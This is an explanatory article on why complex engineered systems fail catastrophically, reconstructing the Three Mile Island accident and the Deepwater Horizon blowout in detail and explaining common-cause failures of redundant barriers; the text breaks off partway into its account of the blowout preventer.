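# Complex engineering systems prone to catastrophic failure, and what they imply for managing powerful technologies

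## What makes some engineered systems prone to catastrophic failure?

Nuclear reactors, deepwater oil wells, chemical plants and spacecraft are among the few engineered systems in which a fault can kill many people or destroy the whole installation. Most run for years without a serious accident, but some have failed catastrophically despite backup equipment and experienced operators, as happened in 2010 when an oil well blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico. Engineers and sociologists have studied such accidents closely since the 1970s. They agree on a good deal about how the accidents unfold, but on much less about whether anyone can prevent them.

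Most breakdowns are simple. A tyre bursts and the driver fits the spare. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), called this a "discrete" accident, in which one piece of equipment fails, or one person slips, and the rest of the system copes as its designers intended. Now suppose that the spare is also flat, the driver's phone has died, and the car has stopped just past a blind bend. The danger comes from the combination of these minor problems, so it can't be traced to a single part that needs replacing. Perrow called this a *system accident* or *normal accident*, in which several failures interact unexpectedly although none would be serious alone.

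### The basic terms

A *socio-technical system* is equipment together with the people, organisations and rules that design, run and regulate it. A city's bus service, for example, includes the drivers, mechanics, timetable and licensing office as well as the buses. If a bus loses its brakes, the cause may be a worn part or a timetable that leaves mechanics no time for inspections.

A *hazard* is a system state that can lead to a loss, such as a pan of oil on a hot stove. A *barrier* is any device, test, procedure or human decision meant to stop the hazard from becoming a loss. In a kitchen, the smoke alarm is a barrier, and so is the cook's habit of staying in the room. If the alarm's battery has died and nobody has tested the alarm since, the kitchen has a *latent failure*, a defect that goes unnoticed until someone needs the defective part.

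A system has *interactive complexity* when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that are hard to see. In an old house, for example, a bedroom heater may blow a fuse that also feeds the freezer in the garage, and the owner discovers the connection only two days later, when the freezer has thawed. A system has *tight coupling* when it has no slack, so trouble in one part reaches others before anyone can step in. A journey with forty minutes between flights is tightly coupled because a late first flight can make the traveller miss the second, whereas an overnight layover would absorb the same delay.

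Complexity makes it hard for people to see what is going wrong in a system, and tight coupling leaves them little time to find out. Four men in the control room of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania faced both problems in March 1979.

### Three Mile Island

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant ten miles southeast of Harrisburg, heated water in a reactor under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. Pumps circulated this water in a closed loop between the reactor's core of uranium fuel and two steam generators. There it heated a separate supply of water, the feedwater, which turned to steam and drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, roughly half water and half steam, kept the pressure in the reactor's loop steady.

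At Three Mile Island, no instrument showed how much water covered the reactor core. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the vessel around the core was always full in normal operation, so a gauge seemed unnecessary. Operators relied instead on the water level in the pressurizer, and assumed that the core was covered if that level was high enough.

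The feedwater pumps at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stopped just after 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), which gives the fullest account of what followed, traced the stoppage to a trivial fault. Water had probably leaked into the air lines that worked the valves of a feedwater purifier, as it had at least twice before.

With no feedwater to absorb its heat, the water in the reactor's loop grew hotter and expanded, and the pressure rose. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to lower the pressure. Eight seconds after the first pump had stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the fission. So far everything had gone as the designers intended. But the radioactive fission products kept giving off heat, about 6 per cent as much as the fission had, and the core still needed water to carry it away.

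Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open. The operators concluded from a light on the control panel that it had shut. The light showed only that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, which was the command to close, and nothing on the panel directly showed the valve's position. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons, over a third of the water in the reactor's cooling system, escaped through the valve and through a drain line that the operators had opened.

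That light had been added as a cheap remedy after an earlier failure. According to Perrow, valves of this type had already failed at least eleven times at other plants and once at Unit 2, when the operators had no easy way to tell whether the valve was open.

A second fault already existed. The emergency feedwater pumps had started automatically, but a valve on each of their two lines was closed, possibly since a test two days earlier, so the steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes. A maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. After eight minutes, one of them, Craig Faust, found the closed valves and opened them. The Commission judged that the delay had no significant effect on the outcome, though it added to the confusion.

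The decision to cut back the emergency water supply wrecked the reactor. Two minutes into the accident, the pressure dropped sharply, and emergency pumps meant to protect against such a leak began injecting about 1,000 gallons a minute into the reactor's loop. But the water level in the pressurizer was rising, and the operators had been taught to fear letting it fill completely, or "going solid", because pressure then becomes hard to control and equipment may be damaged. About two and a half minutes after the injection began, the operator Edward Frederick shut down one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

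A minute or so later, the water in the loop started to boil. Steam bubbles pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer, so the gauge rose while the core was losing the water that covered it. Because the rising gauge made the reactor look fuller, the operators drained off more water.

Another clue came at 4:11, when an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building, the concrete structure around the reactor. The pipe below the relief valve also reached 285°F, and an emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But that valve or another had been leaking slightly, so the pipe was often close to 200°F on ordinary days, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, attributed the reading to leftover heat. More than 100 alarms had gone off in the first minutes, and Faust told the Commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel."

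Soon after 5:00 the four big pumps that circulated the reactor's water began to shake, because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators feared the pumps would be damaged, so they switched two off at 5:14 and the others 27 minutes later. By about 6:00 some of the metal tubes that held the fuel had burst. At 6:22 the operators closed a backup valve behind the relief valve, which stopped the leak. Accounts conflict over whose idea this was; Frederick testified at one point that he and his colleagues could think of nothing else to do. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the twelve-foot core stood above the water, and the operators didn't turn the injection pumps up again until nearly an hour after they had closed the valve. The station manager declared a general emergency at 7:24.

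Part of the reactor core at Three Mile Island melted. The President's Commission estimated that the tubes around 90 per cent of the fuel rods had failed, and that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the reactor could be repaired. It never ran again. Hardly any radioactivity escaped. Between 13 and 17 curies of iodine got out, while 7.5 million curies stayed inside the reactor's cooling system. The NRC gives an average dose of about 1 millirem for the two million people living around the plant, compared with about 6 millirem from a chest X-ray. Three Mile Island is the founding case in the study of catastrophic failure, even though the last barrier held and the radiation did no detectable harm to anyone's health. Researchers value it for its almost second-by-second record.

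### What the President's Commission found

Several other investigations blamed the operators for the accident at Three Mile Island. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but denied that this fully explained what went wrong. The operators' training had barely covered serious accidents, and they could have read the procedures for this one as instructions to do what they did. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and at one point the printer that logged the alarms was more than an hour and a half behind.

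The best evidence against blaming the Three Mile Island accident on careless operators is that a different crew had already responded to the same readings in the same way. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor also came from Babcock & Wilcox. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the injection of cooling water. They avoided a serious accident because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent power and someone closed the backup valve after about twenty minutes.

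Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox who saw the danger wrote a memorandum urging the company to give operators clear instructions, but the company sent none. Perrow traced the memorandum to the customer service department, where staff were again worried about going solid, and it stayed there for months. A colleague eventually asked about it at the water cooler and was told, in effect, that there was no problem, but could not tell which problem the answer meant. The Commission called this a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised and studied safety questions but nobody carried them through to a decision.

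The regulator's licensing reviews concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, which happens so fast that only automatic equipment can respond. They paid too little attention to small leaks, which develop slowly and leave much more to the operators. A 1974 study for the government had already shown that small leaks were far more likely and could do the same damage. The President's Commission observed that, by the study's figures, the United States had run reactors for long enough that it should have expected an accident like this one.

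The Commission therefore looked for the cause in the "system" that builds, runs and regulates nuclear plants, and concluded that, given all these deficiencies, such an accident was "eventually inevitable". This leaves open that a better-run industry could have avoided one, whereas Perrow held that such accidents will happen even in the best plants. He also thought the Commission had not gone far enough in clearing the operators, since its report still said they should have known what was happening. He preferred the conclusion of the Essex Corporation, an NRC consultant, which attributed the human errors to the equipment, the way it presented information, the procedures and the training.

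### How the study of such accidents began

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, had identified some of this before the accident. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) compared the public inquiries into three disasters and found recurring features, including rigid beliefs inside institutions, neglect of complaints from outsiders, a tendency to play down danger as it emerged, and "decoy" problems that drew attention away from the real one. His 1978 book, subtitled *The Failure of Foresight*, drew on eleven years of British inquiries. Nick Pidgeon later updated it as Turner and Pidgeon's *Man-made Disasters* (1997).

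Turner's main idea was that a disaster has an "incubation period". *Barry Turner*, a review of his work (Bills, Costello and Cattani, 2023), describes how an organisation starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and matching precautions. Events that contradict those beliefs then pile up unnoticed. Three Mile Island fits this pattern closely, although Turner wrote before it happened. The earlier incident at Davis-Besse, the stalled memorandum and the drain pipe that always ran hot all belong to its incubation period, and the closed feedwater valves drew attention away from the real problem.

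According to the NRC, the results of the change of outlook after 1979 included new training for operators, better control-room instruments and programmes for sharing operating experience between plants. One interpretation of the accident, given in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), is that it was a case of slow drift, in which the staff handled small anomalies informally until the workarounds became normal practice. The hot drain pipe is good evidence of drift, but drift does not explain the misleading level in the pressurizer, which came from the physics of boiling water and would have misled a stricter crew as well.

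The field is divided mainly over whether such accidents can be prevented. Those who think they can be prevented can point to the memorandum, which described the danger precisely a year ahead. Perrow replied that warnings stand out only afterwards, since American plants were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year and nobody could have known which one to act on. Downer (2010) goes further in *Anatomy of a Disaster*. He uses the case of an airliner whose fuselage failed in flight in 1988 to argue that some failures involve no error and that nobody could have foreseen them even in principle.

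People who believe catastrophic failures can be prevented disagree about whether to change design, organisation or regulation. One seemingly obvious design change is a gauge for the water over the reactor core, but an official of Babcock & Wilcox was reluctant to encourage it because he expected it to create other problems. An organisational remedy is to share what one plant has learned with all the others. After the Three Mile Island accident, the company finally instructed plants to keep the injection running, but within months, by Perrow's account, the instruction proved dangerous at another plant and the experts largely reversed it. On regulation, the President's Commission wanted fundamental changes at the NRC, but it also warned that the rulebook had grown so large that the industry mistook compliance for safety.

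## What went wrong in the Deepwater Horizon's well?

BP drilled the Macondo well about 50 miles off the coast of Louisiana, in roughly 5,000 feet of water. Its engineers in Houston designed the well, but other companies did most of the physical work. Transocean supplied the Deepwater Horizon rig and its drilling crew, and Halliburton supplied the cement. Two BP employees on board, the well site leaders, directed the crew and kept in touch with the engineers on shore.

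By 20 April 2010, the drilling was finished and BP had found oil. The well blew out while the crew was closing it so that a smaller, cheaper rig could start production later. The main account is *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama set up to investigate. The Commission blamed a series of separate mistakes, traced most of them to poor management, and denied that a deepwater blowout was "a statistical inevitability".

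### The weight of the mud

Oil and gas at the bottom of a deep well are under enormous pressure. Drillers hold them back with *mud*, a dense fluid that they pump down the drill pipe and back up around the outside of it. The mud must be heavy enough to keep oil and gas out of the well, but not so heavy that it cracks the rock and leaks away. Drillers call an inflow of oil or gas a *kick*, and an uncontrolled kick becomes a blowout.

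The pressure of a standing column of mud, in pounds per square inch (psi), is 0.052 times its density in pounds per gallon times its depth in feet. At 18,193 feet, 14.0-pound mud exerts about 13,240 psi. Pumping the mud adds pressure through friction, and engineers express the total as the density of a heavier mud that would exert the same pressure standing still. BP's engineers calculated that 14.0-pound mud would exert as much pressure while circulating as standing mud of nearly 14.5 pounds, an increase of nearly 470 psi.

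The rock at Macondo could not safely take that increase. *Well Design and Construction* (National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, 2012) put the rock's breaking point at about 14.3 pounds per gallon, and the lightest mud that would hold back every fluid in the well at 14.1. That gap of 0.2 pounds is about 190 psi, less than 1.5 per cent of the total pressure. The report recommended a margin of at least 0.5 pounds until the industry agrees on a standard.

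A layer of salt water set the lower limit on the mud's weight. The oil and gas were at a lower pressure, equivalent to mud weighing 12.6 to 13.1 pounds per gallon, so the mud held them back comfortably as long as it stayed in the well.

### Long string or liner

The crew had struggled with Macondo for months. The National Commission's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) records two earlier kicks, both of which the crew caught, and the loss of about 16,000 barrels of mud, which cost BP more than $13 million. On 9 April the rock at 18,193 feet cracked and mud drained into it. The crew plugged the cracks with 172 barrels of thick fluid, but the engineers concluded that they had "run out of drilling margin" and stopped at 18,360 feet, more than 1,200 feet short of the target.

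Next, the crew had to line the bottom of the well with steel pipe, called *casing*, and fill the space between the pipe and the rock with cement. BP had planned to use a *long string*, a continuous pipe from the seafloor to the bottom of the well. The alternative was a *liner*, a shorter pipe that hangs from the casing above it. A liner is easier to cement because the crew can rotate it to dislodge stray mud, and its hanger contains its own seal. But it costs more to finish and has more joints that could leak over the years.

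In mid-April Halliburton's computer models suggested that cement would not reliably seal a long string, and BP's team switched to a liner, though others in BP resisted. An in-house cementing expert then found errors in the data fed to the model, and the corrected results suggested that cement could reliably seal a long string. According to the Chief Counsel's Report, BP's reasons for choosing the long string included a saving of $7 million to $10 million and a fear of pressure building up between the pipes, which had destroyed one of its wells in 1999. Brian Morel, one of the engineers, called Macondo "a nightmare well which has everyone all over the place" when he apologised to a colleague for the late changes.

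Senior managers reviewed this decision and approved it in writing, so it was not careless. The Chief Counsel criticized the engineers for looking for a way to make the long string work instead of asking which design suited the rock. The National Commission said the long string made a good cement job harder to achieve, but did not claim that it caused the blowout.

### Six centralizers instead of 21

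Crews pump cement down the inside of the casing, out at the bottom and up the space around it. If the casing leans to one side, the cement flows up the wider side of that space and leaves a channel of mud on the narrower side. Oil and gas can later escape through that channel. *Centralizers*, which fit around the casing, hold it in the middle of the hole.

BP's original design called for 16 or more centralizers, but its supplier had only six of the screw-in type that the team trusted. On 15 April Jesse Gagliano, a Halliburton engineer, ran a simulation that predicted channels in the cement if BP used only six. BP flew 15 more to the rig. These slid over the casing, and John Guide, who led BP's wells team, feared that pieces would come loose and jam. He also said that installing them would take ten hours. Guide prevailed, and the crew installed six.

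Brett Cocales, another BP engineer, thought the extra centralizers were worth having, but ended his e-mail, "who cares, it's done, end of story, [we] will probably be fine". BP did not tell Halliburton about the decision, and Halliburton found out only because one of its engineers overheard a conversation on the rig. BP's investigation later concluded that the 15 centralizers might have been the right kind after all.

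This notorious episode is weak evidence about the physical cause of the blowout. The National Commission found no proof that the missing centralizers led to it, and the National Academy of Engineering committee noted that Halliburton's simulation had not used the best available data. The episode is much better evidence of how BP's team made decisions. The team considered the risk that a centralizer might jam but gave little thought to the risk that the cement might fail.

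### The float valves

Two flap valves near the bottom of the casing, called *float valves*, should let cement out and stop it from flowing back in. While the crew lowers the casing, a small tube holds the valves open so that mud can pass through. The crew then pumps mud through the tube fast enough to push the tube out, and the valves spring shut.

On the afternoon of 19 April the casing was in place, but the crew could not get mud to flow through it. They raised the pressure in steps. On the ninth attempt it reached 3,142 psi, more than four times the design pressure of 750 psi, and mud suddenly began to move. BP's team took this to mean that the valves had closed.

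The inference was poor because the tube comes out in response to flow, and pressure alone will not move it. The manufacturer specified a flow of about 6 barrels a minute, but the crew never pumped more than about 4. The high pressure may only have cleared debris from the bottom of the casing. Afterwards the mud circulated at only 340 psi, although the mud contractor had predicted 570, and the team decided the gauge was broken.

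The National Academy of Engineering committee concluded that the valves probably never sealed. When the crew released the pressure after cementing, about 5 barrels of mud flowed back. The committee calculated that the expansion of the compressed mud accounted for only 3.4 barrels, so the rest must have come through the valves. The National Commission doubted that anyone would ever know whether the valves had closed. The committee's calculation is persuasive, but the backflow gave the men on the rig little reason for suspicion, because their own models had predicted 5 barrels.

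### The cement

BP's engineers designed the cement job mainly to avoid cracking the rock again. Before cementing, crews normally clean a well by pumping in enough mud to push the mud at the bottom up to the surface. At Macondo that would have taken 2,760 barrels, but the crew pumped about 350. They also pumped the cement slowly and used only about 60 barrels of it. This was enough to reach the federal minimum of 500 feet above the highest oil or gas layer. BP's own guidelines set the minimum at 1,000 feet unless a reliable measurement confirmed where the cement had gone.

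Halliburton lightened most of the cement with tiny nitrogen bubbles, which reduced its density from about 16.7 pounds per gallon to 14.5. The foam works only if the bubbles stay small and separate until the cement hardens, because merged bubbles leave it porous.

Halliburton's laboratory tested the foam's stability four times. Two tests in February and one in mid-April indicated that it was unstable. The staff then increased the sample's conditioning time to three hours and began a fourth test at about 2:00 a.m. on 18 April. Halliburton finished pumping the cement into the well at 12:40 a.m. on 20 April, before the 48 hours that the test would normally take had passed. The foam arguably passed the test, but BP did not receive the result until six days after the blowout. BP had one of the February results in an e-mail attachment, and the National Commission found no sign that anyone at the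 company had examined it.

After the blowout, the oil company Chevron tested the cement recipe for the Commission, and the results strongly suggested that the foam was unstable. The National Academy of Engineering committee warned against relying on such tests, because laboratories ran them at atmospheric pressure, while the pressure at the bottom of the Macondo well was about 13,300 psi.

The committee was more worried about the order in which Halliburton pumped the cement. Halliburton pumped plain cement weighing 16.7 pounds per gallon on top of foam that weighed only about 6 pounds per gallon near the surface, before the pressure compressed its bubbles. The plain cement probably sank into the foam. Plain cement was supposed to fill the *shoe track*, the last stretch of casing below the float valves, but the committee thought weaker foam had probably ended up there.

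Foamed cement develops only about 35 per cent of the strength of plain cement. The crew tested the well to check the cement about 16 hours after pumping it. The committee calculated that, during the test, the reservoir pushed on the cement with about 1,000 psi more than the fluid inside the casing did. Foam containing as little as 5 per cent mud would not have withstood that pressure, so the test may have crushed the cement.

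A team from the oilfield company Schlumberger was on the rig, ready to run a *cement log*, which uses sound to detect gaps behind the casing. BP sent the team home on the morning of 20 April because no fluid had leaked into the rock during cementing. That was a good sign about the rock, but the cement could still have formed channels, mixed with mud or become unstable.

Even so, a log might well have missed the fault. It cannot examine the shoe track, and it works best after the cement has fully hardened, which can take more than 48 hours. Erosion on the recovered equipment indicates that the oil and gas came up inside the casing, and therefore probably through the shoe track and the float valves. The Commission still thought BP should have run a log or found equivalent evidence. BP did neither, so its only direct check on the cement was the negative-pressure test that evening.

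### Taking the mud away

Before the Deepwater Horizon could leave, its crew had to carry out a *temporary abandonment*, which meant sealing the well and disconnecting two large pieces of equipment. The *blowout preventer* was a 400-ton stack of valves on top of the well, and the *riser* was the pipe, about a mile long, that connected it to the rig. BP's team changed the procedure repeatedly from 12 April onwards, and the National Commission found no evidence of a formal risk assessment. The well site leaders first saw the final version on the morning of 20 April. It had seven steps:

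1. Pump up the pressure inside the casing to check for leaks.
2. Lower the drill pipe to 8,367 feet, which was 3,300 feet below the seafloor.
3. Replace the mud between that depth and the blowout preventer with seawater.
4. Carry out the negative-pressure test.
5. Replace the mud in the riser with seawater.
6. Set a cement plug at 8,367 feet as a backup.
7. Lock the casing to the wellhead.

This plan's weakness was that the crew would remove the mud before setting the backup plug. The blowout preventer had to stay open during step 5, so the cement at the bottom would be the only physical barrier between the reservoir and the rig.

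The formula for mud pressure shows how much depended on that cement. Seawater, at about 8.6 pounds per gallon, would replace 14.0-pound mud over a height of 8,367 feet. The pressure would fall by 0.052 × (14.0 − 8.6) × 8,367, or about 2,350 psi, which matches the Commission's figure. (The Commission elsewhere gives the mud's weight as roughly 14.5 pounds, which would make the loss nearly 2,570 psi.) The fluid in the well would then exert about 10,890 psi at 18,193 feet. The oil and gas at that depth had a pressure equivalent to that of 12.6- to 13.1-pound mud, or 11,920 to 12,390 psi. With seawater in place of that mud, the reservoir would therefore push into the well with roughly 1,000 to 1,500 psi more pressure than the fluid exerted against it.

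BP placed the plug so deep to leave room for the last step, locking the casing. This took 100,000 pounds of force, which the engineers planned to get from the weight of 3,000 feet of pipe hanging below the lock. The BP employee in charge of these locks in the Gulf told the Commission's staff that he had recommended heavier pipe and a plug only about 1,300 feet down. BP could also have set the plug before emptying the riser, or put heavier mud in the well below. The Commission could not find out why BP did neither.

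### The negative-pressure test

At noon the crew raised the pressure in the well to 2,500 psi and monitored it for half an hour. The pressure held, so the casing was not leaking outwards. The test did not load the cement, because a rubber plug above it blocked the pressure.

In a *negative-pressure test*, the crew instead takes pressure off the well, as removing the mud later would, and watches for fluid coming in. If the cement is sound, the pressure falls to zero and stays there. If fluid keeps flowing out, or the pressure builds up again after the crew closes the pipe, the well is leaking.

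To prepare for the test, the crew pumped seawater down the drill pipe to push the mud up past the blowout preventer. They then closed a thick rubber ring in the preventer around the drill pipe, to keep the weight of the mud in the riser off the well. They had pumped a fluid called a *spacer* between the mud and the seawater to keep the two apart. BP had ordered a spacer made from leftover fluid meant for plugging cracks in rock. Once that fluid had been through the well, BP could legally dump it overboard instead of disposing of it on land as hazardous waste. Nobody at BP or on the rig had used such a mixture as a spacer before.

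The test began at 5:00 p.m. The crew opened the drill pipe to release the pressure but could not get it below 266 psi, and when they closed the pipe, the pressure jumped to 1,262 psi. They noticed that spacer was leaking down past the rubber ring and tightened the ring. On the second attempt the pressure reached zero but climbed back to at least 773 psi. On the third it climbed from zero to 1,400 psi.

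A reading of 1,400 psi is within the range that an open path to the reservoir would produce, and the Commission could find no explanation except a leak into the well. The men on the rig explained it differently. Both of BP's well site leaders said that Jason Anderson, a Transocean supervisor, attributed the reading to a "bladder effect", in which the heavy mud in the riser pressed on the rubber ring, which passed the pressure on to the drill pipe. The Commission and the National Academy of Engineering committee both rejected this theory. Transocean has questioned whether Anderson proposed it, since only BP employees reported that he did.

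Don Vidrine, one of the well site leaders, then insisted on repeating the test with the *kill line*, a narrow pipe that runs from the rig to the blowout preventer. When the crew opened it, a little water came out, then nothing for 30 minutes. Meanwhile, the drill pipe stayed at 1,400 psi. Both pipes led to the same well, so their pressures should have matched. The thick spacer may have clogged the kill line, or someone may have left a valve shut. At 8:00 p.m. the well site leaders, after consulting the crew, declared the test a success. The National Academy of Engineering committee thought the crew would probably have discovered the leak if they had opened the drill pipe again.

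Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who had no gauge for the water over the core, the crew at Macondo had a correct reading but dismissed it. The Commission thought the crew had assumed from the start that the well could not be flowing, and had kept testing and finding explanations until the results seemed to fit that assumption.

Their preparation gave them little reason to doubt that assumption. No regulation required the test or described how to do it. Neither BP nor Transocean had a written procedure for interpreting the results or had formally trained its staff to do so. BP's engineers on shore knew how difficult the cement job had been, but they had mostly not told the men testing it. Bob Kaluza, the other well site leader, was on his first tour in that role on the Deepwater Horizon. The room was also crowded, with one shift handing over to the next and visiting executives passing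 through.

Transocean had received a clear warning four months earlier. On 23 December 2009, gas entered the riser of one of its rigs in the North Sea while the crew was replacing mud with seawater. That crew had also relied on a single barrier that had passed a negative-pressure test, but they shut the well in time. Transocean prepared a presentation that included the warning "Tested barriers can fail." By the company's own account, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon never received it.

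### The last hour

At 8:02 p.m. the crew opened the rubber ring and began replacing the mud in the riser with seawater. Dewey Revette, the driller, watched for kicks with two assistants and Joseph Keith, whose job was to monitor data from the well. The best sign of a kick is more fluid coming out of the well than going in. But the crew was switching the returning mud from one storage pit to another and emptying other tanks into the same system, so the volumes were hard to follow. Drill pipe pressure is a less reliable sign, because many things can change it, but it is the main surviving record. The rig's fuller set of data sank with it, and nobody can be sure what was on Revette's screen.

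For almost an hour the pressure fell steadily, as it should when light seawater replaces heavy mud. Then, from 9:01 to 9:08, it rose from 1,250 to 1,350 psi, although the pumps were running at a constant rate. Oil and gas were probably entering the well and pushing heavy mud up past the drill pipe. At about the same time, the last of the mud from the riser was reaching the rig, and the crew was preparing for a required pollution test on the spacer behind it.

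The crew stopped the pumps for that test at 9:08. With the pumps off, the pressure should have stayed level or dropped, but in six minutes it rose by about 250 psi. The National Commission considered this a clear signal, but nobody appears to have noticed it. A mud engineer was testing a sample for oil, and Vidrine was waiting for the result. Keith checked for flow by eye and later said he saw none. The Commission thought the well was almost certainly flowing by then. It suggested that Keith either looked too briefly or was watching a section of pipe that the crew had already closed off.

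At 9:14 the crew restarted the pumps, which hid the rise in pressure. They were now sending the returning spacer straight overboard, bypassing the storage pits and a meter that measured flow out of the well. At 9:18 a relief valve blew on one of the pumps. Revette sent a group including Wyatt Kemp, Shane Roshto and Adam Weise to repair it, and they were still working on it when the rig exploded.

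At about 9:20, Randy Ezell, a senior Transocean supervisor, called Anderson to ask about the negative-pressure test and the removal of the mud. Anderson told him that both had gone well and added, "I've got this."

Shortly before 9:30 Revette noticed that the drill pipe and the kill line were at different pressures, as they had been during the test. The crew stopped the pumps to investigate. The pressure in the drill pipe dipped and then rose by 550 psi in five and a half minutes. A ship's officer who came in then saw Revette and Anderson calmly discussing the difference. At 9:36 Revette had a crewman release pressure from the drill pipe. The pressure fell but immediately began to climb again. Neither man closed the well or checked whether it was flowing.

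At 9:39 the pressure stopped rising and began to fall, probably because oil and gas had pushed the heavy mud up past the drill pipe and were filling the space around it. Gas rising from the seafloor to the rig could expand more than a hundredfold, and it accelerated as it expanded.

Mud burst onto the rig floor between 9:40 and 9:43. The crew immediately closed one of the blowout preventer's rubber rings and sent the flow into a separator built for small amounts of gas, although they could have sent it overboard. At 9:45 Stephen Curtis, an assistant driller, called Ezell to say the well was blowing out. Gas was already above the preventer, moving up the riser. Alarms for flammable gas sounded at about 9:47, and the first explosion followed at about 9:49. The preventer, which was the last barrier, did not seal the well.

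According to *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012), a report by the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, oil and gas had been flowing into the well for more than 50 minutes before anyone realised. The National Commission judged that the crew could have prevented the blowout, or at least greatly reduced its effects, if they had reacted in time. It also criticised a system in which safety depended on the right person looking at the right data at the right moment during a 12-hour shift, with no automatic alarm.

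### Time, money and proof

The rig was expensive and the work was running late, so BP may have taken risks to save money. The National Commission tested this idea by listing nine decisions that had increased the risk, and found that a safer alternative existed in every case.

| Decision | Did it save time? | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Not waiting for more centralizers of the preferred type | Yes | BP on shore |
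| Not waiting for the foam test, or not redesigning the cement | Yes | Halliburton, and perhaps BP, on shore |
| Not running the cement log | Yes | BP on shore |
| Making the spacer from leftover fluid | Yes | BP on shore |
| Emptying the riser of mud before setting the plug | Unclear | BP on shore |
| Setting the plug 3,000 feet below the seafloor, in seawater | Unclear | BP on shore, with federal approval |
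| Installing no extra barriers during the abandonment | Yes | BP on shore |
| Not investigating the odd results of the negative-pressure test | Yes | BP, and perhaps Transocean, on the rig |
| Bypassing the pits and doing other jobs while replacing the mud | Yes | Transocean, and perhaps BP, on the rig |

Seven of the nine decisions in the table saved time. The Commission declined to say that anyone had knowingly chosen a riskier option because it was cheaper. It criticized BP's team for having no formal way to check that a quicker method was as safe as the slower one. The table is also evidence against a simple story of greed, because the Commission could not tell whether the decision it found most troubling in the abandonment plan, to empty the riser before setting the plug, saved any time.

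It also could not prove how much each decision had contributed to the blowout. The casing design, the centralizers, the float valves and the foam are all relevant to why the cement failed, but the evidence lies more than two miles beneath the seabed. It is much clearer how the failed cement job led to a blowout. The crew removed the mud with no second barrier in place, after a test had shown that the well was leaking. If the mud had stayed in the well, the bad cement would have been a latent failure that was expensive to repair.

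### The toll

Eleven men died on the Deepwater Horizon, and 16 others suffered serious injuries. Revette and Anderson were among the dead, so nobody will know how they understood the last readings. The rig burned for about a day and a half and then sank.

Oil flowed from the broken well for 87 days. The official estimate, which the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council adopted, is that nearly 5 million barrels escaped into the Gulf of Mexico. It was the largest offshore oil spill in American history.

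## Why do backups and safety devices fail together?

Designers of hazardous systems expect parts to break and people to make mistakes, so they put several barriers between a hazard and a loss. The best-known description of this arrangement is the *Swiss cheese model*, which James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, set out in 1990. Each barrier is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. Some holes are latent failures, and others open when somebody makes a mistake on the day. If a hazard gets through one slice, the next usually stops it, and an accident happens only when holes in every slice line up.

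BP taught its staff much the same idea. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), an investigation of the blowout preventer, quotes a company manual: "Even the best barrier will not achieve perfect reliability. It will have holes."

The picture relies on an easily overlooked assumption that the barriers fail independently, so a hole in one slice does not make a hole in the next more likely. But real barriers often share a manufacturer, a maintenance crew, a power supply or a basement. When several fail at once for the same reason, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*.

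### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose a system has three barriers, and each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. This rate is realistic, since Norway's regulator enforces a guideline that requires a blowout preventer to do slightly better when sealing a well, not counting the chance that nobody presses the button. If the three barriers fail independently, they will all fail together once in a million times (100 × 100 × 100).

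Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables all three. Each barrier fails once in 100 demands, so the shared cause occurs once in 1,000. The remaining failures are still independent, and the chance that all three barriers suffer one at once is 0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009, or less than one in a million. The whole system therefore fails about once in 1,000 demands, almost always because of the shared cause. That is a thousand times as often as the first calculation predicted, although no single barrier has become less reliable.

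A fourth barrier of the same kind would hardly help. It would cut the chance of all the barriers failing independently to about one in 100 million demands, but the shared cause would still disable all four once in 1,000 demands. The figure of a tenth is only an illustration. Engineers find the true fraction hard to estimate because common-cause failures are rare and often come from something nobody had considered.

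### The blowout preventer and its two control pods

The preventer on the Macondo well was a 57-foot stack of devices that could close the well in different ways.

| Part | Number | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber ring (annular preventer) | 2 | Seal the space around the drill pipe, or an open hole |
| Pipe ram | 3 | Seal the space around the drill pipe, at higher pressure |
| Casing shear ram | 1 | Cut thick pipe, but not seal the well |
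| Blind shear ram | 1 | Cut the drill pipe and seal the well |

The stack had less redundancy than the table suggests. One of the three pipe rams was installed upside down for tests and could not hold back a blowout. Only the blind shear ram could close off both the drill pipe and the space around it. The crew on the rig, an underwater robot or automatic emergency systems could trigger this ram, but all three relied on the same pair of blades. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council describe a 2002 risk assessment of this preventer that had already attributed 56 per cent of the predicted failures of the emergency disconnection system to a single valve that fed the ram.

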